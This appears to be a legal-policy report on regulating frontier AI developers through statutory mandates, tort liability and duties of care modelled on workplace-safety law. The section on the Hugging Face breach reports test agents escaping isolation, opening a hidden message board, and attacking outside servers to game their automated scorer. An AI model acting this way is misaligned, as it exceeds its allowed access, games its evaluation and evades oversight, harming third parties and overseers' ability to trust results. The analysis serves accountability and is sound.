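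Justice Stephen Markman, writing for the majority, considered how much power the law gave the governor and how long it lasted. It covered almost anything the legislature itself could do under the police power, and it had no end date, because the governor decided when the emergency was over. He found that "reasonable" and "necessary" gave her practically no guidance in using a power that large. Chief Justice Bridget McCormack dissented, arguing that the legislature had been as precise as the subject allowed, since nobody can list emergencies in advance.

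McCormack is right about the wording, and her argument applies well to AI. Markman's concern about duration is stronger, because the legislature could easily have required the governor to return for approval after a month or two. A Michigan law limited to frontier models would delegate far less power than the 1945 law did, so the ruling would not necessarily defeat it. But the state should not rely on the words "reasonable" and "necessary" alone.

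New York's highest court usually leaves the statute standing and strikes down the rule. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's Public Health Council had restricted smoking in many indoor public places, under a law that let it deal with matters affecting public health. The court held that the Council had made policy that belonged to the legislature, for four reasons:

- It had exempted bars and some other businesses for economic reasons that had nothing to do with health.
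- It had written a complete set of rules from scratch, with no legislative policy to fill in.
- Legislators had considered about 40 bills on the subject over the previous decade or so and had failed to agree.
- The rules required no special expertise in health.

The same court used this reasoning in 2014 against New York City's Board of Health, which had barred restaurants, cinemas and similar businesses from selling sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 ounces. It ruled, by four votes to two, that the board had weighed health against personal choice and business interests, which was a job for elected legislators. But in 2018 it let the board require flu vaccinations for young children in childcare. In that case, the law specifically mentioned vaccination and the link to health was direct.

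An AI regulator in New York would have a strong case on expertise, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities requires specialist knowledge. Its case would be weaker if it adopted a measure that legislators had repeatedly debated and failed to pass, or if it exempted small developers to protect the local technology industry. It is hard to predict how courts will apply *Boreali*, because almost every sensible safety rule takes some account of cost. A legislature can help by stating in the statute that the regulator should consider cost and may exempt small companies.

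### Drafting a mandate that will survive

A legislature could write that a regulator "may take any measure it considers appropriate to protect the public from AI". Or it could let the regulator suspend a covered model for up to 30 days after finding, in writing, a significant risk that the model will help cause mass casualties or disable essential infrastructure. The second version is much more likely to survive in federal and state courts, but each of its limits has drawbacks.

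Naming the risks gives the regulator a policy to follow and limits its authority, but an unlisted danger may fall outside the law. A catch-all phrase helps less than drafters might hope. The 1944 health law ended its list with "other measures", and the Supreme Court interpreted those words in light of the measures listed before them, such as fumigation and pest extermination. A better catch-all would cover any event of a given severity, such as one likely to kill more than a certain number of people, whatever its cause.

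The legislature should explicitly name the regulator's strongest powers, especially the powers to suspend a model, require approval before release and charge fees. This is the best protection against a major questions challenge. However, a court may infer that any strong power missing from the list was left out on purpose, which would make it harder for the regulator to adopt a new remedy later. Explicit powers are also harder to pass, because opponents can see exactly what they are voting on.

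Required findings would answer Nalbandian's main objection and give a reviewing court something to check. They also take time and evidence, which a regulator may lack in an emergency. US drug law has a workable compromise. The Attorney General can temporarily ban a new drug when this is "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety", after considering three factors about its abuse and risk to public health. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 1991, when such a ban lasted a year and could be extended by six months. An AI statute could likewise require only a brief finding for a short suspension, and a full finding for a longer one.

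A computing threshold limits which companies are covered but does little to guide what the regulator may do to them, so it cannot replace the other limits, just as a $5 trillion cap could not. Letting the regulator update the threshold carries some legal risk. The legislature can reduce that risk by stating what the updated threshold must track, such as a model's ability to carry out a serious cyberattack without human help.

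Expiry dates address Markman's complaint about unlimited duration, and federal judges have also been more comfortable with temporary powers. But a legislature may let a useful power lapse by accident. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend a federal programme that protected high-risk chemical plants from terrorists, but the Senate did not act in time and the programme's legal authority expired. It is safer to put short limits on individual orders and a much longer one on the mandate itself, so that a regulator must keep justifying each suspension but does not lose its powers because of one missed vote.

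## What do developers already owe the public under liability law?

Frontier developers already owe the public reasonable care, even if no legislature has given a regulator authority over them. The duty comes from tort law, the mostly judge-made rules that let people sue whoever wrongfully injured them. These rules vary by state. Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

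Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused her damage of a kind the law compensates. How hard this is depends on whether a person misused the model or the model did something harmful that nobody asked for.

A lawsuit filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in April 2026 alleges misuse of ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026) quotes the complaint of the plaintiff, a woman suing as Jane Doe, whose claims remain allegations. She says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT to write clinical-style psychological reports meant to humiliate her. In August 2025, OpenAI's automated safety system flagged his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and shut it down, but an employee restored it the next day. In November, Doe told OpenAI he was stalking her. The company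 called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then, she says, did nothing. Police arrested him in January.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is an example of the other kind, because no customer had told OpenAI's model to attack anyone.

### Duty

Everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), a company owes this duty to anyone it foreseeably endangers, including people who have never dealt with it. If an escaped model physically damaged a stranger's equipment, the developer would have trouble arguing that it owed the stranger no duty of care.

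Holding a developer liable for misuse is harder, because courts do not usually make one person responsible for controlling another. One exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. OpenAI is not a therapist, but Doe could argue that it knew at least as much about the danger. But some courts have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for shootings, even foreseeable ones. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to disagree about AI misuse as they have about guns.

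OpenAI is contesting the point in Florida, where survivors and victims' families have sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. In September 2026 it argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Curley's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (2026). In October it added that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, according to Field's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (2026). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, as Mathur-Ashton reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (25 November 2026). OpenAI's argument that it could not have known would be much weaker against Doe, who says she told the company who was threatening her.

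One federal court has allowed a claim based on a developer's duty to a user. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother blamed a role-playing chatbot for her son's suicide. According to Fathom, an organisation that advocates private oversight of AI, the judge let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the developers knew of the product's dangers and created a foreseeable risk by releasing it. The ruling was preliminary, so the judge had to assume that her allegations were true, and it does not bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide whether the developers were careless.

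### Breach and the tugboats

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would in the same position. The obvious defence is that it did what every other developer does.

In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm, rejecting the defence that most tug owners did not supply radios. The *T. J. Hooper* and another tug were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928 when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that had persuaded others to take shelter. Hand reasoned that reliable receivers were cheap and that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

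The rule matters a great deal for frontier AI because a handful of companies set the industry's customs. If none of them runs an inexpensive test that would reveal a serious danger, a developer can't excuse its own failure by pointing to the others. Custom helps the injured person more than the developer. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts treat a failure to follow industry safety standards as strong evidence of negligence, and a breach of a safety statute as even stronger evidence.

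Judges may nevertheless give a developer credit for being better than its rivals. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court rejected a defamation claim by a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge observed that OpenAI led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and that Walters had not shown what more a reasonable company would have done. The second reason is better, because leading the industry doesn't show that a company took reasonable care if the whole industry is careless.

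### Putting numbers on care

Hand later expressed the test for breach as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner who fails to take a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L. When a precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

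Suppose a monitoring system costs $3 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $400 million cyberattack from 2% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $4 million a year (1% of $400 million), so a developer that leaves it out is negligent. If the system cost $5 million, leaving it out would be reasonable.

In practice, nobody knows P nearly this precisely for a frontier model, and juries mostly weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden without doing the multiplication. The burden includes more than the developer's spending. A filter that blocks attackers may also block hospital staff checking their own network for weaknesses, and a court can count that loss as part of the burden.

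If Doe's allegations are true, breach may be the easiest part of her case to prove, since keeping a flagged account closed is a small burden. OpenAI could reply that automated systems flag many harmless users and that it employs human reviewers for this reason. That would justify human review, but it would not explain why the company ignored a later warning from the alleged victim.

When a model causes harm by itself, the injured person may not know what the developer did wrong. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer negligence from the behaviour alone if the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a child to commit suicide. English judges allowed a similar inference in 1863, after a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse and hit a man, because barrels do not normally fall out of warehouses unless somebody has been careless. Under a stronger version of his proposal, the developer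 would have to prove that it had taken care. Ramakrishnan expects that most people with such claims could eventually find enough evidence without this help, but that the cost of finding it would reduce their settlements or deter them from suing.

A single bad conversation is less convincing evidence of negligence than a single falling barrel, because a model that handles billions of conversations will probably produce some terrible ones even if its developer was careful. The weaker version of the rule allows for this, because the jury may infer negligence but does not have to, and the developer can present its test records in its defense.

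### Causation

The injured person must also show that the harm would not have happened without the developer's carelessness. Someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Even if she does, the developer can argue that the thief would have succeeded with a rival's model or a free one. Several companies may also have modified or resold the model before the thief used it.

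A criminal's misuse of a model can break the chain of causation between the developer's conduct and the victim's injury, but usually only if the misuse was unforeseeable. Developers have spent years publishing warnings about how criminals might misuse their models, which helps plaintiffs argue that the misuse was foreseeable.

Causation can differ even between two victims of the same event. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. The two estates sued separately. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss the son's case as a duplicate, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. According to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that whether the model caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions is not necessarily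 the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide. He did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty.

A 2025 California law bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The parents of a 19-year-old who died of an overdose cite the law in a suit they filed against OpenAI in May 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026). They still have to prove that ChatGPT's advice led to his death.

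### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Negligence law mainly compensates physical injury and property damage. It covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, partly because judges worry about unlimited claims. This limit could matter even in a case like the Hugging Face break-in, where a court might classify the cost of investigating the intrusion as a purely financial loss.

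Ramakrishnan gives two examples of people the current rules would leave without a remedy. In one, a company carelessly releases an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. In the other, a chatbot has sexualised conversations with a child, who suffers severe distress. A human who did either could be liable for an intentional wrong, but a model is not a legal person, and the developer did not intend either act.

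He would extend the developer's duty by borrowing from the law of intentional wrongs and crimes. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to release an agent that does what the law would forbid a person to do. This answers much of the worry about unlimited claims, because a user who only lost money on mediocre advice would still have no case. The duty would be hard to apply where the wrong depends on a state of mind. Fraud requires a person to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is, and a court would have to decide whether a model's false statement was more like a lie or an honest mistake. The example of the child avoids this problem, so judges could sensibly start with cases like it.

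### Strict liability for catastrophes

Some scholars and campaigners would hold developers strictly liable, which means without proof of carelessness. Under strict liability, a person who stores explosives in a town pays for the damage from an explosion even if he took every precaution. Courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, a category they rarely expand. They consider how severe the risk is, whether reasonable care can remove it, and how common and valuable the activity is.

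A legislature could add frontier AI itself. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would make frontier developers strictly liable for harm that reaches any of these levels:

- at least 100 deaths, or substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, in one event or over 12 months
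- more than $1 billion in property damage over 12 months
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure

Every frontier developer that contributed to the model could be liable for the full amount, and could then recover shares from the others. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years, including those involving models others derived from it.

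Ramakrishnan objects that a developer collects only part of the benefit its model provides. A model that finds software flaws may save hospitals and power companies far more than they pay for it. If the developer must also pay for every catastrophe, however careful it was, it may withhold a model that would do more good than harm. The Future of Life Institute bill justifies this liability on the grounds that reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger, and that the companies profiting from the activity should bear the remaining risk because no victim could absorb or insure against it.

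The high thresholds strengthen this answer because they leave everyday harms to ordinary negligence law. But the models most useful for defending infrastructure are often also the most capable of attacking it, and the bill sets no minimum figure for "significant disruption". Strict liability would be easier to justify if the bill set one.

### Models as products

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective goods. In cases about a product's design, many courts ask whether a safer design was reasonable, which is close to a negligence test, even though product liability is often called strict.

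It is unclear whether a model is a product. The *Garcia* judge treated the chatbot as one because the claims concerned specific design features. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), and in the Florida shooting cases it denies that ChatGPT is a product. The answer may decide many of the claims in California, where in February 2026 a court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI be coordinated.

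The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had altered the model in an unforeseeable way that caused the harm. In deciding whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether people could realistically have stopped it, how well the developer had secured it, and how thoroughly the developer had tested it. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records would have counted against the developer. The act would also codify the *T. J. Hooper* rule that following industry practice does not by itself defeat a claim.

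Ramakrishnan mainly objects that product liability normally applies to things a company has sold or distributed. It would therefore not cover stolen models, many open-weight releases and models that a company uses only internally. This gap already matters, because OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Hugging Face. The bill addresses the gap only indirectly, by preserving negligence claims for people whom product liability law does not help. That is probably enough, as long as legislators do not treat the bill as a complete solution.

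### Protection in exchange for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes reducing liability for developers that accept outside supervision. A government commission would license several private bodies to write safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer over its customers' misuse of a model unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Developers would remain liable for their own use of models, including a model's escape during internal testing.

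Ball argues that intelligence, like electricity, has too many uses for its supplier to be held liable for all of them. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company just because the fraudster used a phone. He also doubts that juries without expertise should set the industry's safety standards, in whatever order the cases arrive.

The telephone comparison is weak for a company that can monitor its customers. A phone company does not normally know that a caller is planning a crime, whereas OpenAI's system allegedly flagged Doe's stalker. Under the proposal, Doe would have to prove something close to recklessness. She might be able to, given her warning, but a victim of ordinary carelessness would get nothing. Ball replies that audits would prevent harm, while courts compensate victims inefficiently. He estimates that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches victims.

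He also suggests a softer version, in which the law would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could prove otherwise. This seems better, because developers would still gain something by joining and the people they harmed could still sue.

Developers might also all choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's licence, and every company that body had certified would lose protection at once. But officials may hesitate to do this to a body that certifies most of the industry.

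### What damages cannot do

Courts award damages only after someone has been harmed, often years later. Fathom recognises how hard it is for a juror to decide whether a company chose reasonable tests a decade earlier, when the field was new. By then, developers may learn little from the verdict about what to do next. Most cases also settle, so they produce no precedent.

The threat of damages also weakens when the possible loss exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a developer is worth $10 billion and could spend $300 million on a safeguard that makes a $100 billion disaster one percentage point less likely. The safeguard prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so under Hand's formula the developer would be negligent to omit it. But its owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, so for them the safeguard prevents an expected loss of at most $100 million. If they care only about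 money, they will not buy it, even under strict liability.

Some losses have no obvious plaintiff. If AI-generated falsehoods distort an election, everyone is slightly worse off, but nobody has an injury that a court can easily value. Public officials can sue over some of these losses. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that on 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general each sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Such suits need a statute that covers the conduct, and consumer law was not written to address catastrophic risk.

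Liability can even discourage developers from looking for danger, because a company that investigates a risk and records its findings may be creating evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan considers this especially troubling because the public relies on developers to discover what their models can do. The product liability bill would reduce the problem by counting inadequate testing against a developer, but only after an injured person sued. A regulator could require the tests and see the results before a model's release.

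## How would a general statutory duty of care work?

A legislature can write a duty of care into a statute and have a public agency enforce it. The agency can act on a dangerous practice before it hurts anyone, and it does not need a plaintiff whose loss a court can value. According to the Future of Life Institute, frontier developers routinely use contracts to pass liability to business customers that have little ability to test the model, but these contracts would not stop the agency from enforcing the duty against the developer.

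Two workplace safety laws from the 1970s are the best working models. Under the American law, the agency must prove that the employer should have done more, while the British law requires the employer to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

### The American general duty clause

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 mostly works through specific standards, such as the limit on benzene exposure. Section 5(a)(1), the "general duty clause", applies to dangers that no standard covers. It requires each employer to keep its workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure its employees.

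"Free" sounds absolute, but courts decided in the 1970s that the clause covers only hazards an employer can prevent, because Congress had meant the duty to be achievable. The D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) lists four things the Secretary of Labor must prove:

1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognized the hazard.
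3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it.
4. There was a feasible way to eliminate the hazard or materially reduce it.

The Secretary must also show that a reasonably prudent employer who knew the industry would have taken the precaution that the citation specifies. An employer can therefore breach a duty that nobody had spelled out, but the government has to say what the employer should have done.

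### The killer whale case

In February 2010 a killer whale pulled a trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into the water during a show at SeaWorld's Orlando park and killed her. OSHA, which enforces the Act, had no standard for working with killer whales, so it cited SeaWorld under the general duty clause and proposed a $70,000 penalty for a wilful violation. An administrative judge found the violation serious but not wilful, and reduced the penalty to $7,000. To comply, SeaWorld would have to keep its trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance from the whales during shows.

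SeaWorld argued that it had already controlled the risk by rewarding whales for good behaviour and teaching trainers to spot signs of aggression. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it by two votes to one. Most of the evidence that SeaWorld recognized the hazard came from its own files. Its incident reports described attacks that came without warning signs, its managers had repeatedly urged caution, and it had special rules for Tilikum, who had killed another trainer in 1991. Feasibility was easy to prove because, after Brancheau's death, SeaWorld had separated Tilikum from his trainers and stopped in-water performances with all its whales.

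SeaWorld also argued that a risk inherent in a business cannot be a recognized hazard. It relied on an earlier ruling about Pelron, a chemical manufacturer. In that case the government had defined the hazard as the mere possibility that a dangerous chemical would accumulate, and Pelron could have eliminated that possibility only by closing the plant. The majority replied that SeaWorld could prevent the hazard in its own case and still put on nearly the same show.

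Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, dissented. He argued that close contact with whales was part of the show, just as tackling is part of football. The Labor Department accepted that it could not ban tackling, and he saw no reasonable difference between the two. He thought that legislatures, state regulators and tort courts could restrict dangerous entertainment, but he did not believe that Congress had implicitly given the Labor Department that power in 1970.

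The majority read the statute better, since it contains no exception for entertainment. But it did not really explain why football is different, and held that SeaWorld had raised the comparison too late. In July 2025 OSHA proposed a rule that would adopt much of the dissent. According to Fisher Phillips' *OSHA Proposes Major Limit on Enforcing General Duty Clause Violations*, OSHA would stop using the clause against inherently risky professional activities if the employer had taken reasonable measures that did not change the nature of the activity. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* objects that this revives the old idea that workers accept the dangers of their jobs, and says other industries are already being urged to ask for the same treatment.

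A frontier developer could adapt Kavanaugh's argument and say that some danger is inherent in its product, because a model that writes good software can also find security flaws. His point about willing participants would not help the developer, because people whose hospital or bank a model attacks never agreed to the risk. Because of the major questions doctrine, an AI statute should still specify whether the regulator may use the general duty to stop an activity or only to make it safer.

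### Britain's duty to the public

The American clause protects only an employer's own workers. Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* protects employees under section 2, and section 3 also requires an employer to run its business so that, "so far as is reasonably practicable", it does not expose anyone else to health or safety risks.

Prosecutors have used section 3 outside industry. In 2007 a jury convicted London's Metropolitan Police under it after officers shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, whom they had mistaken for a suicide bomber. Prosecutors do not need to prove that anyone was injured. In 1993 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of the Science Museum's trustees for exposing the public to a risk of legionnaires' disease from the museum's cooling towers, although nobody had shown that a passer-by inhaled the bacteria. The maximum sentence for breaching the Act is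 two years in prison and an unlimited fine, according to Designing Buildings' *Health and safety at work etc act 1974*.

The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith wrote that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and must do so before any accident. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble are grossly disproportionate to the risk. This is stricter than Learned Hand's formula for negligence, under which a company need not take a precaution that costs even slightly more than the expected loss it would prevent.

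Under section 40 of the Act, once prosecutors have proved that a business exposed people to a real risk, the business must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. Criminal defendants rarely bear this burden. English judges have accepted it partly because an employer knows much more than a prosecutor about its own precautions and what better ones would have cost. That reasoning is at least as strong for a frontier developer, because outsiders usually cannot examine its unreleased models.

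### Gross disproportion in numbers

Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has no formula for deciding when a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, but it reports a rule of thumb that its nuclear inspectors use as a starting point. Under it, a company should spend up to three times the value of the harm that a precaution would prevent when the risk is to workers. For risks to the public, it should spend up to twice that value when the risk is low and up to ten times when it is high.

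HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* imagines a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 each year, and the plant will operate for 25 years. The checklist uses money values from 2003. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* now puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial. Leaving out injuries and discounting, the calculation becomes:

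- Loss from one explosion: 20 × £2,264,000 = £45.28 million
- Expected loss over the plant's life: £45.28 million × 1/100,000 × 25 = £11,320
- Most the company would have to spend, with a factor of ten: £113,200

The company would have to buy an £80,000 device that eliminated the risk, even though that is about seven times the expected loss. It could probably refuse if the device cost £500,000.

### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

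Engineers can estimate how often a chemical plant will explode from the failure records of its valves, pumps and alarms. Nobody has comparable records for catastrophes caused by frontier models. Suppose a safeguard would protect for one year against an AI-assisted attack that would kill 10,000 people. At HSE's current value for preventing a death, the loss would be £22.64 billion, and the developer's obligation would depend almost entirely on the probability of the attack, which nobody knows.

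| Chance of the attack that year | Expected loss | Most the developer would have to spend (factor of ten) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | £22,640 | £226,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | £2.264 million | £22.64 million |
| 1 in 100 | £226.4 million | £2.264 billion |

HSE's checklist recommends repeating such calculations with different assumptions and warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. In this example the uncertainty is a factor of 10,000, so repeating the calculation would show only that the method cannot settle the question.

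Very large losses cause a second problem. The method treats 10,000 deaths in one day as exactly 10,000 times as bad as one death, although a disaster that size could also overwhelm hospitals and emergency services. The death of all eight billion people would count as a loss of about £18 quadrillion, and a one-in-a-billion annual chance of it would justify spending £181 million a year. Anyone who can make a tiny probability of such a loss sound plausible can therefore use the method to justify almost any precaution.

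HSE also counts only the costs that fall on the company. If a developer's filter blocked hospital security staff as well as attackers, the developer could count its lost sales but not the hospital's loss. An AI statute should make developers count both, or it will encourage safeguards that make others less secure.

HSE does not accept a cost-benefit analysis as sufficient proof that a company has done enough, and a company cannot use one to avoid established good practice unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective. These limits are the more useful part of the British model for AI. The burden of proof also matters more when the probabilities are unknown. A British defendant loses if it cannot show gross disproportion, while in the United States gaps in the evidence count against the agency.

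### Duties proposed for AI developers

California nearly enacted a general duty for frontier models in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The final text would have required developers to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. Legislators had replaced an earlier draft's requirement of "reasonable assurance" of safety with the more familiar standard of reasonable care. To judge a developer's care, a court would have considered how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with its rivals' plans.

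*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, a 2026 note in the *Washington University Law Review*, collects the main criticisms of the bill. One was that developers would assess their own risks and might comply only superficially. This is the more serious criticism for a duty of care, because a developer that judges its own conduct will usually find it reasonable, so a regulator would need the power to inspect the developer's tests. Another, which Newsom repeated in his veto message, was that smaller specialised models could be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered. That criticism is about the bill's threshold and would apply equally to a list of specific rules.

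The current federal proposals focus on children. The Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act would require covered platforms to prevent and mitigate harms to minors, and Fathom calls this duty the crux of the bill. Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act includes a duty of care for chatbots. *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* (Nonnecke, 2026) argues that lawsuits help only after a child has been harmed, and that a duty based on reasonableness would demand less of a start-up than of a large company. Nonnecke works for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI regulation.

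Nonnecke is probably right about start-ups, provided that what the law requires of small companies depends on the risks they create as well as on what they can afford. Her comparison with cars and toys is weaker. Both industries have prospered under safety regulation, but much of it consists of specific standards rather than a general duty.

A duty to protect children from chatbots would be easier to apply than a duty to prevent catastrophes. A regulator can study many conversations that went badly and see which design features the chatbots had in common. For catastrophic risks, it will have to rely more on tests and near misses.

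### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents ran in isolated environments with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. The agents found ways to reach the internet and turned an internal file service into a message board.

*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes a separate investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without solving its problems. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting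 those answers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop.
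- On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the file service. OpenAI rebuilt it, and testing resumed.

The main attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

### The breach under the American clause

The clause as written would not cover the breach, because it protects only the employer's workers and only from physical harm. Suppose Congress enacted a version for frontier developers that protected the public from recognized hazards likely to cause death, serious injury or major damage to computer systems.

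The regulator would first have to define the hazard. If it chose "testing a model that can hack", it would repeat the government's mistake in the Pelron case, because developers have to test for dangerous abilities to discover them. A better definition would be running such tests without adequate monitoring in an environment where agents could reach the internet.

OpenAI would probably dispute that it recognized the hazard. It says the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. But other staff had seen it in May, and the clause requires that the employer recognized the hazard, not that every manager did. The regulator could also show that the industry knew of the danger. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical company whose researchers prompt a model to create a computer worm during testing, and the worm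 escapes and spreads worldwide. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions another incident, in May 2026, that OpenAI did not report to European regulators. If OpenAI's staff knew about that incident before July, the case would be stronger.

Severity is the weakest element. The agents took private code and credentials, and no one has reported a physical injury. The regulator would have to argue that agents with this much access could easily have done major damage. The argument is reasonable, but it would be much easier to win if the statute defined "major damage" and expressly covered near misses.

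Feasibility would be easier to prove. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' written reasoning, and used it on many training runs but not on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The July version would probably have worked less well, because OpenAI has since improved the monitor with the benefit of hindsight. But the regulator would only need to prove that monitoring would have materially reduced the hazard. After the breach, OpenAI made monitoring compulsory for this kind of test, much as SeaWorld adopted barriers after Brancheau's death.

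The regulator would probably win if the statute defined harm broadly enough. A case of deliberate misuse would be harder, because a developer has far less control over criminals who use its model than OpenAI had over its own tests. The SeaWorld majority distinguished an earlier case in which a landlord could not control violent residents, and a developer would compare itself to that landlord.

### The breach under the British Act

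If the same tests had taken place in London, they would have been part of OpenAI's business, and Hugging Face's staff and users would have counted as people OpenAI does not employ. But section 3 covers only risks to health or safety, so the theft of code would fall outside it. Prosecutors would have to prove that agents loose on the internet posed a real danger to people, for example by disrupting a hospital's systems. They would not have to show that anyone was hurt, but a court might consider the danger too speculative. A British-style duty for AI would therefore need to cover serious damage to computer systems as well.

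If prosecutors got past that point, OpenAI would have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. It might argue that it had tested the isolated environment and that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about. This would explain why it had not fixed the flaws, but not why it left the tests unmonitored. To justify the lack of monitoring, OpenAI would have to show that the cost of extending its existing monitoring system to the tests was grossly disproportionate to the risk. It would also have to explain why it did not pause the tests after the June alert. It would very probably fail on both points.

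The breach also shows an advantage of a general duty over a specific rule. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to a federal bill after the breach. Such a rule would address the escape but not the problem OpenAI found in its training, where some agents had received rewards after exploiting their environment, which may have taught them to do it again. A general duty would cover both.

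### Fair notice

The main objection to a general duty is that a company can be punished for omitting a precaution that no rule required. SeaWorld raised this as a constitutional objection and pointed out that California's workplace regulator had not cited it after an earlier attack at its San Diego park. The court replied that SeaWorld could have anticipated the precautions because it had used them after earlier incidents. It also noted that the California regulator had warned that trainers in the water could not be guaranteed safe.

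This answer is adequate for SeaWorld, but using a company's own records against it can discourage it from looking for danger, as tort liability does. The rule that industry knowledge also counts reduces this problem, and requiring every developer to record and report incidents would reduce it further.

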